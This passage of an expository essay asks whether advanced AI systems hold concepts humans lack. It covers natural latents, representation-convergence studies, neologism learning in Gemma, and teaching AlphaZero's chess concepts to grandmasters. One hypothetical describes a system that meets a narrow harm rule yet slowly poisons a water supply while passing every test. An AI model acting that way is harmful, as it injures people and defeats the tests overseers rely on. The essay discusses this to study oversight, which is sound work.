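Many philosophers would reject his starting point, because they think there are facts that nobody has sentences for. But even if he is right, the argument doesn't help overseers much. Nagel's nine-year-olds could make the same argument, and "We can express every fact" would be true in their language, because their word "fact" would cover only what their own sentences can state. They still couldn't follow an engineer's explanation of why satellite clocks need correcting for relativity. Similarly, an advanced AI system might be right to say, in its own language, that it knew facts people could not express.

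A different paper by Hofweber is more useful here. *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018) starts from more standard assumptions, on which we may be unable to represent some facts, and argues that the facts we can represent probably form a *sub-algebra* of all the facts. In logic, an algebra of facts or propositions that contains p and q also contains "p and q", "p or q" and "not p". Hofweber concludes that these limits are a reason for humility in metaphysics, the study of reality as a whole, but not in ordinary inquiry.

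If he is right, any yes-or-no question an overseer can ask has an answer she can understand. When she asks whether gloobish water will make children ill, both "It will" and "It won't" are plain English. The system might have reasons for its answer that she could not grasp, and there might be dangers she had no way of asking about. But alien content would not prevent the system from answering clearly about dangers she can name, though she would still have to find out whether the answer was true.

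### Too long to explain

Most of these philosophers set no limit on how long an explanation may take. Overseers don't have unlimited time, so for them there are two different problems. A concept is *inexpressible in principle* if no explanation in human language, however long, would convey it. It is *too costly to express* if some explanation would convey it but nobody could live long enough to give it or take it in. (Yampolskiy's incomprehensibility thesis, about how much of a complete explanation people can follow, is mostly about the second problem.)

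People easily confuse the two, as happened in an online argument about whether an advanced AI could explain its goals to us. One participant thought we would be like chimpanzees hearing about human ethics, and that even "goal" and "explain" might be the wrong words for whatever the AI was doing. Another proposed a test in which the AI would explain its goals to someone, describe several possible futures, and ask her to predict how it would rank them. If the explanation improved her predictions, which no explanation would do for a chimpanzee, it had worked, even if she had no good word for what the AI valued.

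Another participant argued that nothing in an AI's language could be untranslatable in principle. An AI would learn its first language from people, so at least part of what it could say would translate into English. Starting from English, it could learn the rest only if the rest could be explained in terms of that part, and then the rest could be explained in English too.

A critic replied that people learn many new words by noticing patterns, without defining them in old words. This objection is strong because children learn "red" by seeing red things, and an AI with new sensors might learn from examples that no person could perceive. The critic also doubted that translations could always pass through a middle language when memory is limited. This resembles the Saturnian case, except that each step makes the explanation longer. If a concept rests on a hundred layers of other concepts, and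 each layer makes the explanation a thousand times longer, the explanation ends up 10³⁰⁰ times as long as the original.

The critic expected the explanation of a single concept to look like a list of 10²⁰ video clips, each 1,000 hours long and labeled with a number for how much of the concept it contained. If eight billion people divided up the clips and watched day and night, they would need about 1.4 billion years. The other side replied that this would be a practical problem, and that the AI could spend centuries changing our culture until we understood the concept. The two eventually decided that they had mostly been using "translate" differently.

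For an overseer, an explanation that takes a billion years is as useless as none. But the critic gave no reason to think any real concept would take that long to explain, and for a digital network the time has an upper limit. The network consists of its weights and some rules for multiplying and adding them, and we can state both in English. Reading out a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 1,400 working lives, which is far too long but still nearly a million billion times shorter than the clips. (The critic was thinking of a computer the size of a planet, which could have far more weights.) So if stating the network's exact procedure is enough to express its concepts, everything it does can be expressed in principle.

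In the experiment described earlier, language models failed to convey about one concept in twenty to each other, even in the projected limit. This doesn't settle whether those concepts were impossible to express. The models may have failed to find explanations that exist, and adding more words of the same kind may not have helped.

### Whether people can understand anything, given time

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood. An ordinary computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people can similarly understand any explanation that another mind can. Other minds could be faster or remember more, but people can make up for that with computers and other tools. He compares the belief that some explanations are forever beyond us to belief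 in the supernatural.

The usual reply is that following rules on paper is not the same as understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules he writes such good answers that they take him for a fluent speaker. He doesn't understand a word of the conversation. (Some philosophers answer that the man and the rulebook together understand it.)

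Suppose a clerk has the printed weights of the network that detects gloobish water. If he spends ten seconds of arithmetic on each of its trillion weights, he needs about 1.4 million working years to compute one answer. He then knows that the sample is gloobish, but not what gloobishness is or why anyone should care. Given enough time, he would even pass the test of predicting the AI's choices. A better test would be whether he could get the answer with much less work than the network, or notice when the network had made a mistake.

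Deutsch could agree that the clerk understands nothing, because he thinks people understand things by creating explanations, not by carrying out steps. But then the universality of computers is not enough to support his claim, and he needs other evidence that people can create every explanation there is. The history of science is impressive evidence, since brains that evolved to find food have worked out how stars shine, but it includes only the explanations that people have found.

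A participant in the online argument suggested that an explanation beyond us might fill 100,000 pages, none of which made sense unless the reader had most of the others in mind, and that there might be no useful summary. Somebody else had pointed out that they understood *Moby-Dick* without being able to recite it, which is possible because a novel makes sense a chapter at a time. Mathematicians also worked in parts to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 100 people wrote the original proof, which is more than 10,000 pages long, by dividing it up and relying on one another's results. Mathematicians who have read very little of it use the theorem every day. Nobody knows whether there are important truths whose explanations cannot be divided up like this.

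Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that we might lack a way of thinking rather than a way of speaking. If angels had a word "flurg", we could introduce a word for whatever they use it to refer to, much as engineers could with "gloobish". Eklund objects that our word would not represent the thing in the way theirs does. For example, the letter "A" could mean that Socrates is wise, but unlike the English sentence, it would not show that the fact consists of a person having a quality. Richardson replies that we could let the crossbar of the "A" stand for Socrates and the rest of it for being wise. This works because we already understand the sentence about Socrates. With "flurg", we could only declare that our word has the same structure as the angels' word, without knowing what that structure is. Richardson admits that it may be impossible to make such declarations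 in practice.

More usefully, Richardson distinguishes two kinds of linguistic understanding. A person understands a sentence *indirectly* if she knows what it means, in the sense that she can say "This sentence means that the reservoir is flurg." She understands it *directly* if hearing it makes her think the thought it expresses. Richardson thinks people could understand an alien language indirectly, but that understanding it directly might require mental abilities we lack. An engineer with only indirect understanding could still act on a report that the reservoir was flurg if she knew from experience how flurg reservoirs affect people who drink from them.

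### Giving rules to a system with different concepts

People might lack an AI system's concepts, but Cappelen and Dever also worry that the system might lack ours. Their example is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. People cannot give that law to a system that has no concept of injury or harm. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we have to settle whether AI systems have alien content before we can even think about alignment, the problem of getting the systems' goals to match ours.

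This claim is too strong. A dog probably doesn't have our concept of injury, but its owner can train it not to bite, and muzzle it if the training fails. Engineers can similarly stop a system from opening a valve, whatever concepts it has. But they would have to think of every dangerous action in advance, whereas a general rule against harm also covers the ones they missed.

Cappelen and Dever do not think alien content would make such a rule impossible. They suggest looking for a concept in the system that is suitably related to harm. A concept might qualify because facts about human flourishing help determine what it means, or because it plays a part in the system's decisions similar to the part harm plays in ours. They are fairly hopeful about finding such common ground, because people build AI systems to make distinctions that people care about, such as whether a tumour is malignant.

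A close match could still be dangerous. Suppose the concept the engineers find covers every burn, fracture and drowning they test it on, but leaves out damage that takes twenty years to appear. A system that perfectly followed a rule based on that concept could put a slow poison in the water and pass every test until people began to fall ill.

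## Whether different minds form the same concepts from the same world

Cappelen and Dever base their hope of finding something close to our concept of harm in AI systems on how people build those systems. There may be a more general reason for hope. A system that learns to predict the world is learning about the same world we are. If that world really divides into trees, rivers and diseases, the system may end up with those concepts whoever built it.

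The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. He observes that most details of what happens in one part of the world make no difference far away, and that a few numbers can usually summarize the details that do. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature is nearly enough to predict whether it will melt an ice cube. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

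*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites as evidence the fact that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A child who hears "rabbit" a few times does not go on to use it for rabbit parts, as Quine's linguist feared, so she must have narrowed down the possible meanings before she heard the word. But she has the same kind of brain as the adults who taught her, so her success may show only that human brains form similar concepts.

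### Two conditions on a concept

Wentworth and Lorell try to say exactly when two minds must share a concept. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that someone can observe, and let L be a latent variable. L is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows L, neither part carries any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
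- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out L, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

In practice, concepts meet these conditions only approximately. Redundancy then requires H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂) to be small, where H(L | X) is the average number of bits still needed to determine L after seeing X. With many parts, any one of them, or any small group, must be enough to nearly determine L.

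The temperature of a gas that has settled down comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the container, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one corner from those in another. The colour of a bicycle meets only the redundancy condition. Any patch of paint shows that the bicycle is red, but someone who knows the colour can still learn from the front half that there is probably a back wheel.

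Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. If she knew the exact bias, the first batch would tell her nothing more about the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. She can also estimate it from either batch to within about 0.03, so it roughly meets the redundancy condition. (One flip would tell her very little, which is why the example uses batches.)

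Now suppose Carol notes whether heads or tails won the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same winner. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch is missing 0.058 bits about which side won the first. Nearly all of that missing information comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6% of the possibilities. For those coins, each side is about equally likely to win, so nearly a whole bit is missing.

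Since either batch reveals the winner almost perfectly, the bias must nearly determine it too. This follows from a general theorem that anything one can work out from each part separately can also be worked out from anything that mediates between the parts. Once the bias is known, the two batches are independent, so seeing one cannot change what Carol should expect from the other. But if each batch reveals the winner, seeing the first would change what she should expect from the second, unless the bias had already settled the winner. When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the winner.

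### What the theorem guarantees about translation

Two observers now take Carol's place, the water engineer and her AI system. They may explain what they see with quite different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two divide their observations into the same parts, that they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and that each observer's latent mediates between the parts. Under those assumptions, the engineer can be certain that her latent is a function of whatever latent the system uses if and only if hers is natural.

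The theorem about Carol's coin proves the "if" half. For the "only if" half, the system might memorise X₁ and use that as its latent, since anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. The engineer's latent must then be a function of X₁. The system might instead memorise X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

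This partly answers Quine. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that a network's internal concepts could in principle be so different from ours that no faithful mapping exists, although its author doesn't expect this. The theorem describes a class of cases in which a mapping must exist, but it doesn't show how to find one. Wentworth and Lorell say that people and machines would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents. The guarantee also holds in only one direction unless both latents are natural. The engineer's concept must be somewhere in the system's model, but that model may contain a great deal that hers doesn't.

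Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two pressure gauges on the same pipe often give readings that are far off. The true pressure explains why the readings tend to rise and fall together, but neither gauge is accurate enough to determine it.

The assumption about equal probabilities is the hardest to meet. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that natural latents and a related theory called condensation both begin with agreement about a few observable things, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The engineer and the system could easily agree about tomorrow's pressure readings on a familiar pipe. But a system that knows much more than she does will often make different predictions, and near agreement may not be enough.

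*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same project, gives a counterexample. Two observers consider a cable meant to carry messages a million bits long. One is almost certain that whatever goes in comes out. The other is almost certain that the cable is broken and its output is unrelated to its input. Each allows a chance of one in 2⁵⁰ that the other is right. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, but their concepts differ by a million bits. The first observer's natural latent is the whole message, while the second's is empty because that observer expects the two ends of the cable to have nothing in common.

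This is less worrying than it looks, because the two observers do not nearly agree in any ordinary sense. Fifty bits is only about half a sentence, but it is enough evidence to overturn a near-certainty. The observers could settle the matter by sending one message down the cable. Commenters on the post doubted that two learners with similar experience would differ like this. The post also describes another way of choosing the latents. With this method, the observers still disagree about which values to expect, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would mean for the messages. It is still unclear how well this method works in general.

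### What neural networks have in common

The theorem concerns ideal reasoners, so researchers have also compared what real networks learn. A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, their embeddings converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network would infer the reality that produces them.

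Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had embeddings more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, then checked how many of those pictures' captions a language model placed nearest to the first picture's caption. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

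A score of 0.16 is still far above chance. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, it means the two models share between one and two neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about one in a hundred for two unrelated models.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support a thousand tasks than ten, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also describe a possible end point, in which the similarity between two things a and b is

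log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

a measure of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. They prove that some networks would reach it in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description, and neither loses any information. Real captions lose a lot, since "a tree" describes millions of different photographs. When Huh and colleagues replaced short captions with more detailed ones, the language and vision models agreed more closely.

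A year later, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from one text model into those of another without using any text that both had processed. This can only work if the two models arrange their texts in much the same way. The translations closely matched the target model's own embeddings, even between models with different designs and training data. Jha and colleagues present this partly as a security problem, because someone who stole only the embeddings could learn sensitive information about the original documents.

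### Who is near whom

The most careful test so far supports a weaker hypothesis than the Platonic one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks are unrelated. One reason is that, on measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data, the score two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the embedding length and n is the number of examples. Another is that researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances at a high score.

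To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, then measured how much similarity remained. They repeated this many times to find what scores chance could produce, and counted only similarity above that level. They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions.

The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and one popular measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. For another overall measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better networks increasingly agree about which things are near each other, but not about how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern with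 video.

A vision model and a language model may both place oaks next to beeches but differ in how far they place oaks from lamp posts. Their agreement about close neighbors is useful to an overseer who wants to know which cases a system treats alike, but less useful if she wants to know how much worse the system rates one outcome than another.

Other critics doubt that there is a single thing for networks to converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have reached no consensus about what it would be. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings are alike but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that representations cannot converge on the probabilities of events in the world because those probabilities are not a representation. Huh and colleagues could answer that they meant the end point in their formula,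 which is a representation, though real networks may never reach it.

A more serious objection is that two networks can match perfectly and both be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. With the smudged scans, similarity cannot show whether a network's internal state represents tumours or tumours-or-smudges. A second network trained on the same hospital's scans would probably pick up the smudge too, so the two networks' embeddings would look very similar, and a researcher might take this as a sign that both had learned about cancer. (If externalists are right about reference, comparing embeddings could not settle what the networks' words refer to either.) The paper suggests looking instead at how a system uses its representations in particular tasks.

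### Whether models also converge with people

Nearly all this evidence compares networks that learned from pictures people took and sentences people wrote. People photograph things that interest them and write captions using concepts they already have. The networks may therefore agree because they all learned from people, rather than because the world leads different minds to the same concepts. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that researchers often set out to build systems that imitate human reasoning.

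The reason for the agreement may not matter much to overseers of today's systems. A system that learned the word "valve" from human manuals is likely to group valves as engineers do, which helps the engineer whether the grouping comes from the manuals or from the nature of valves. But the reason matters for predictions about future systems, because agreement that comes from human data could fade as systems learn more from their own experiments and sensors, while agreement that comes from the world should last.

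Some direct evidence compares networks with people. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which the activity of networks resembles activity in the brain, and others in which networks judge the similarity of pictures much as people do, without being trained to. They also worked out which colours tend to occur together in photographs and, separately, which colour words language models treat as related. Both analyses produced roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. The photographs look like the stronger evidence because they involve no human words, but they still partly reflect human vision, since cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of cone.

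*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a test of whether brains are part of the same convergence. If larger and better models come closer to representing reality, and brains represent it too, then whatever improves the models should also make them more like brains. A positive result would support the hypothesis, but it could also arise because language models learn from text that people wrote. Comparisons with brains also have statistical problems like those in comparisons between networks. Gröger and colleagues cite research showing that the choice of measure can change which model looks most like a brain, and that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit brain data without working like a brain.

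A better test would use systems that learned without human examples, such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Even then, Huh and colleagues expect convergence only between systems that must perform many different tasks. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a specialised system may do best with shortcuts that represent nothing real.

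### Agreeing about trees

The evidence so far is mostly about coarse concepts. To pick the ten nearest neighbours of a tree from 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures, a model may only have to choose other plants over footballers and churches. Two models could pass this test every time and still differ completely in how they tell a healthy oak from a dying one.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's website, makes a sensible distinction between everyday and theoretical concepts. It argues that a more advanced system is unlikely to replace everyday concepts such as "dog", because there may be no better way to tell which things are dogs than by the features people already use. But we have changed our basic ideas about physics many times since the ancient Greeks, and a system that went beyond human physics would probably change them again. The essay also expects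 new concepts in specialised fields. Nobody would think of the concept of a pawn without chess, and an AI system may take up activities for which we have no concepts.

The mathematics of natural latents supports the same conclusion. A system that memorised Carol's whole first batch would hold, on average, about 720 bits of detail that don't follow from the coin's bias. This extra knowledge would be harmless, because none of it would help anyone who knows the bias to predict the second batch. If a human concept does mediate between two parts of the world, the details it leaves out about one part don't improve predictions of the other.

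"Tree" doesn't mediate like this for everything that matters. Suppose a park keeper uses an AI system to decide which trees to fell beside a road. They agree on what counts as a tree, but even someone who knows that something is a tree can learn from fungus at the foot of its trunk that it is more likely to fall in the next gale. The keeper connects the two through another concept, decay. The system may have found twenty more such connections in years of radar scans and storm records. The keeper has no concepts for these, and her predictions differ from the system's. The theorem's assumptions fail in these cases, so it guarantees nothing about them. She could adopt the system's predictions once they had proved reliable, but she would still have no concept of her own to explain them.

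Huh and colleagues suggest a similar limit for networks: when one system receives much less information than another, the two can agree only up to the information they share. A system with better sensors than ours could therefore have all our everyday concepts and still get most of its advantage from distinctions we never make.

How much a gap in concepts matters to an overseer depends on what she has to decide. A three-year-old and an expert on fungi agree about what a mushroom is, but nearly everything the expert knows is about differences between mushrooms that the child can't see, including which ones are deadly. Their shared concept is still enough for the expert to keep the child safe by teaching her one rule, never to eat a mushroom she finds outdoors.

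## Teaching people new concepts and giving them names

The expert could also teach the child to tell deadly mushrooms from edible ones. This would take far longer than teaching her one rule, but she could then pick mushrooms for herself. Similarly, when an AI system draws distinctions its overseers don't, they can rely on rules and tests or try to learn the distinctions.

### Two overlapping sets

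In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, H and M. Researchers who look inside networks usually search for concepts that people already have, such as truth or safety, so they mostly explore the overlap. Hewitt and colleagues care more about the part of M outside H. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37, because nobody has yet worked out what general idea, if any, lay behind it.

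AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet McGrath and colleagues' *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be detected in the numbers inside its network. This is better evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts than agreement between networks that all learned from human text, although AlphaZero was still playing a game that people invented.

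Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, and they propose coining words, or *neologisms*, for the concepts that one side has and the other lacks. They also suspect that some concepts the two sides seem to share are actually different. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a new name, such as "sentiment-M", to remind researchers that it may differ from the human concept in ways nobody has checked.

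A useful word needs the right level of detail. English has no word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table, because hardly anyone would use it. "Thing" applies to almost everything, so it conveys very little. A complete record of a network's calculations is, like the word for the chairs, too specific to be useful as a concept. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is too vague to predict the next move. A word like "doomscroll" is between these extremes. It leaves out whose phone it was and what the news was, so people can reuse it.

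The concept also has to be one that people can grasp with help, even if they couldn't yet grasp it alone. Hewitt and colleagues borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. A word for a concept that people couldn't grasp even with help would let them mention it without understanding it, as the engineers could with "gloobish".

One objection to coining new words is that a long description can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would communicate badly, and could not go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to name concepts that take too long to describe, but it doesn't help with concepts that are inexpressible in principle, if there are any.

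### A near equivalent, or the concept itself

People don't always have to learn a machine's concept to deal with it. They can instead find something among their own concepts that corresponds to it closely enough, which Cappelen and Dever call *bridging*. For example, a description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows but unavoidably leaves some out. The correspondence can also be a rule. Some philosophers think "I am hungry" expresses a property, being hungry, which the speaker ascribes to herself. Others think it expresses a proposition about a particular person. Neither side's contents include the other's, but each can interpret the other by matching "A ascribes P to herself" with "A is P".

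*Integration* means that people adopt the concept. They learn to use it as the system does, and perhaps add a word for it to their language. As with "gloobish", they then have to make the new word mean the same thing as the system's word.

Bridging a new concept to a familiar one is quicker than learning it, but the match may fail in the cases that matter. Suppose the water engineer decides that "gloobish" is close enough to "contaminated by old pipes". She can use this immediately, and it may work for years, until the system flags gloobish water in a town with new pipes. She would be less surprised if she had learned to recognise gloobish samples herself, but that would have taken months, and she might never have needed the skill.

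### Adding a word to a language model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to coin words that a language model can use. They worked with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, as follows:

1. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding started as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word.
2. They collected questions and added "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new word in the blank. They paired each question with an answer that showed the concept, such as a one-sentence answer, and with one of the model's usual answers.
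3. They adjusted the new embedding to make the model more likely to give the first kind of answer. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.
4. They asked the model what the word meant. They call this *self-verbalization*.
5. They put the model's description in place of the word and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

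In its simplest form, step 3 searches for the embedding e that minimises the average of −log P(y | x, e), where x is a question containing the new word and y is an answer that shows the concept. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with a formula that also favours embeddings that make y more likely relative to the model's usual answer.

Without step 5, the method would only be a conversation, and a model can give a plausible description of a word that has nothing to do with what the word makes it do. The score is how far the word moves the model's answers from its usual ones toward the training examples, as a share of the gap between them. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the answers down to about two sentences.

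| What the word asked for | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, but Gemma had help from a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemma answered a twelve-part questionnaire about each word, and Gemini turned the answers into a description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes relied on the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content. If Gemma kept using "like" while answering, Gemini could have identified the concept even if no answer described it. A score above 100% also indicates an inexact match.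 The description of wrong answers, for instance, produced answers that were even more wrong than the examples.

People already had all seven concepts. The experiment therefore shows that people can check a model's description of a concept when they know what the answer should be. An overseer could still run the plug-in test on an unfamiliar concept, but she would need a way to measure whether the two sets of answers were alike.

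### What "lack" means to Gemma

In an early, informal experiment, the researchers trained a new word to produce one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. They were surprised when it suggested "lack". They took this for a failure, but then tried adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, it replied, "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

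Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on models. Hewitt's blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that when someone asks Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer, the reply doesn't have the same terse tone. "Lack" may therefore describe what the model learned better than the researchers' own label does. An overseer who read "lack" in a system's report and took it in its ordinary English sense would be misled, even though the model had described its concept rather well.

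Gemma's other odd synonyms may partly reflect the word that training started from. The new words for flattery and for overusing "like" both started from the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the flattery word included "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique". For the other word they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. This doesn't explain "lack" so easily, because training in that experiment started from a word with little meaning of its own.

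Two experiments came closer to teaching people the model's own concepts. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers out of five, then trained a word on the contrast between the answers it scored highest and lowest. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave ones that averaged 3.8, and when asked for "extremely not good" ones, it gave answers that averaged 3.2. The difference is small because Gemma gave nearly everything a 4. But the word did reveal something about how Gemma scores answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

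In the later paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. People can define this quality in a sentence but can't recognise it by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. The word therefore helps people control the quality without learning to recognise it. The blog post acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

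### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people a machine's concepts without using words. They looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human chess players lacked, then taught them to four of the world's best players.

They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. An idea behind such a disagreement was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. The program chooses its moves by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it had rejected. At each step t, the network represents the position in the preferred line by a list of numbers z⁺(t), and the position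 in a rejected line by z⁻(t). The researchers looked for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step,

where v · z means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If v stands for a concept, the concept is at least as strong all along the line that AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality points the other way.) They took the v whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, because this sets many entries to zero and so leaves out irrelevant information. The method would miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

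It also produces many candidates that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version less than 20% of the time on positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

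The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. From each set they extracted basic patterns that could be combined to rebuild a concept. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately than the same number of human patterns, at every number they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. A concept that passes may still be familiar to people, since grandmasters may know an idea that they seldom get to play.

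The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the acknowledgements in Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. All four have held world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. They tried four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

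In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the position around Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the researchers thought combining it with this kind of queen sacrifice might be new. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

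| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lessons and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The preprint describes one player who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved valuing space on the board above material. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

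### What the scores leave open

Four people are too few to show how often this kind of teaching works, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Nearly half of the improvement came from one player, whose score started at zero and so could not fall. The other three players' combined score rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39.

Schut and colleagues report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted the average) of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. If scores changed by whole puzzles, rising for eight concepts, staying the same for three and falling for two, with an average gain of 0.85, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice 0.3, so it probably wasn't luck alone.

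Even a real improvement may not come from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that the lesson might have primed players to look for strange moves in general, although they think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. Players may also have got used to the puzzles, or the second set may have been easier by chance, since the researchers split the puzzles at random into small sets.

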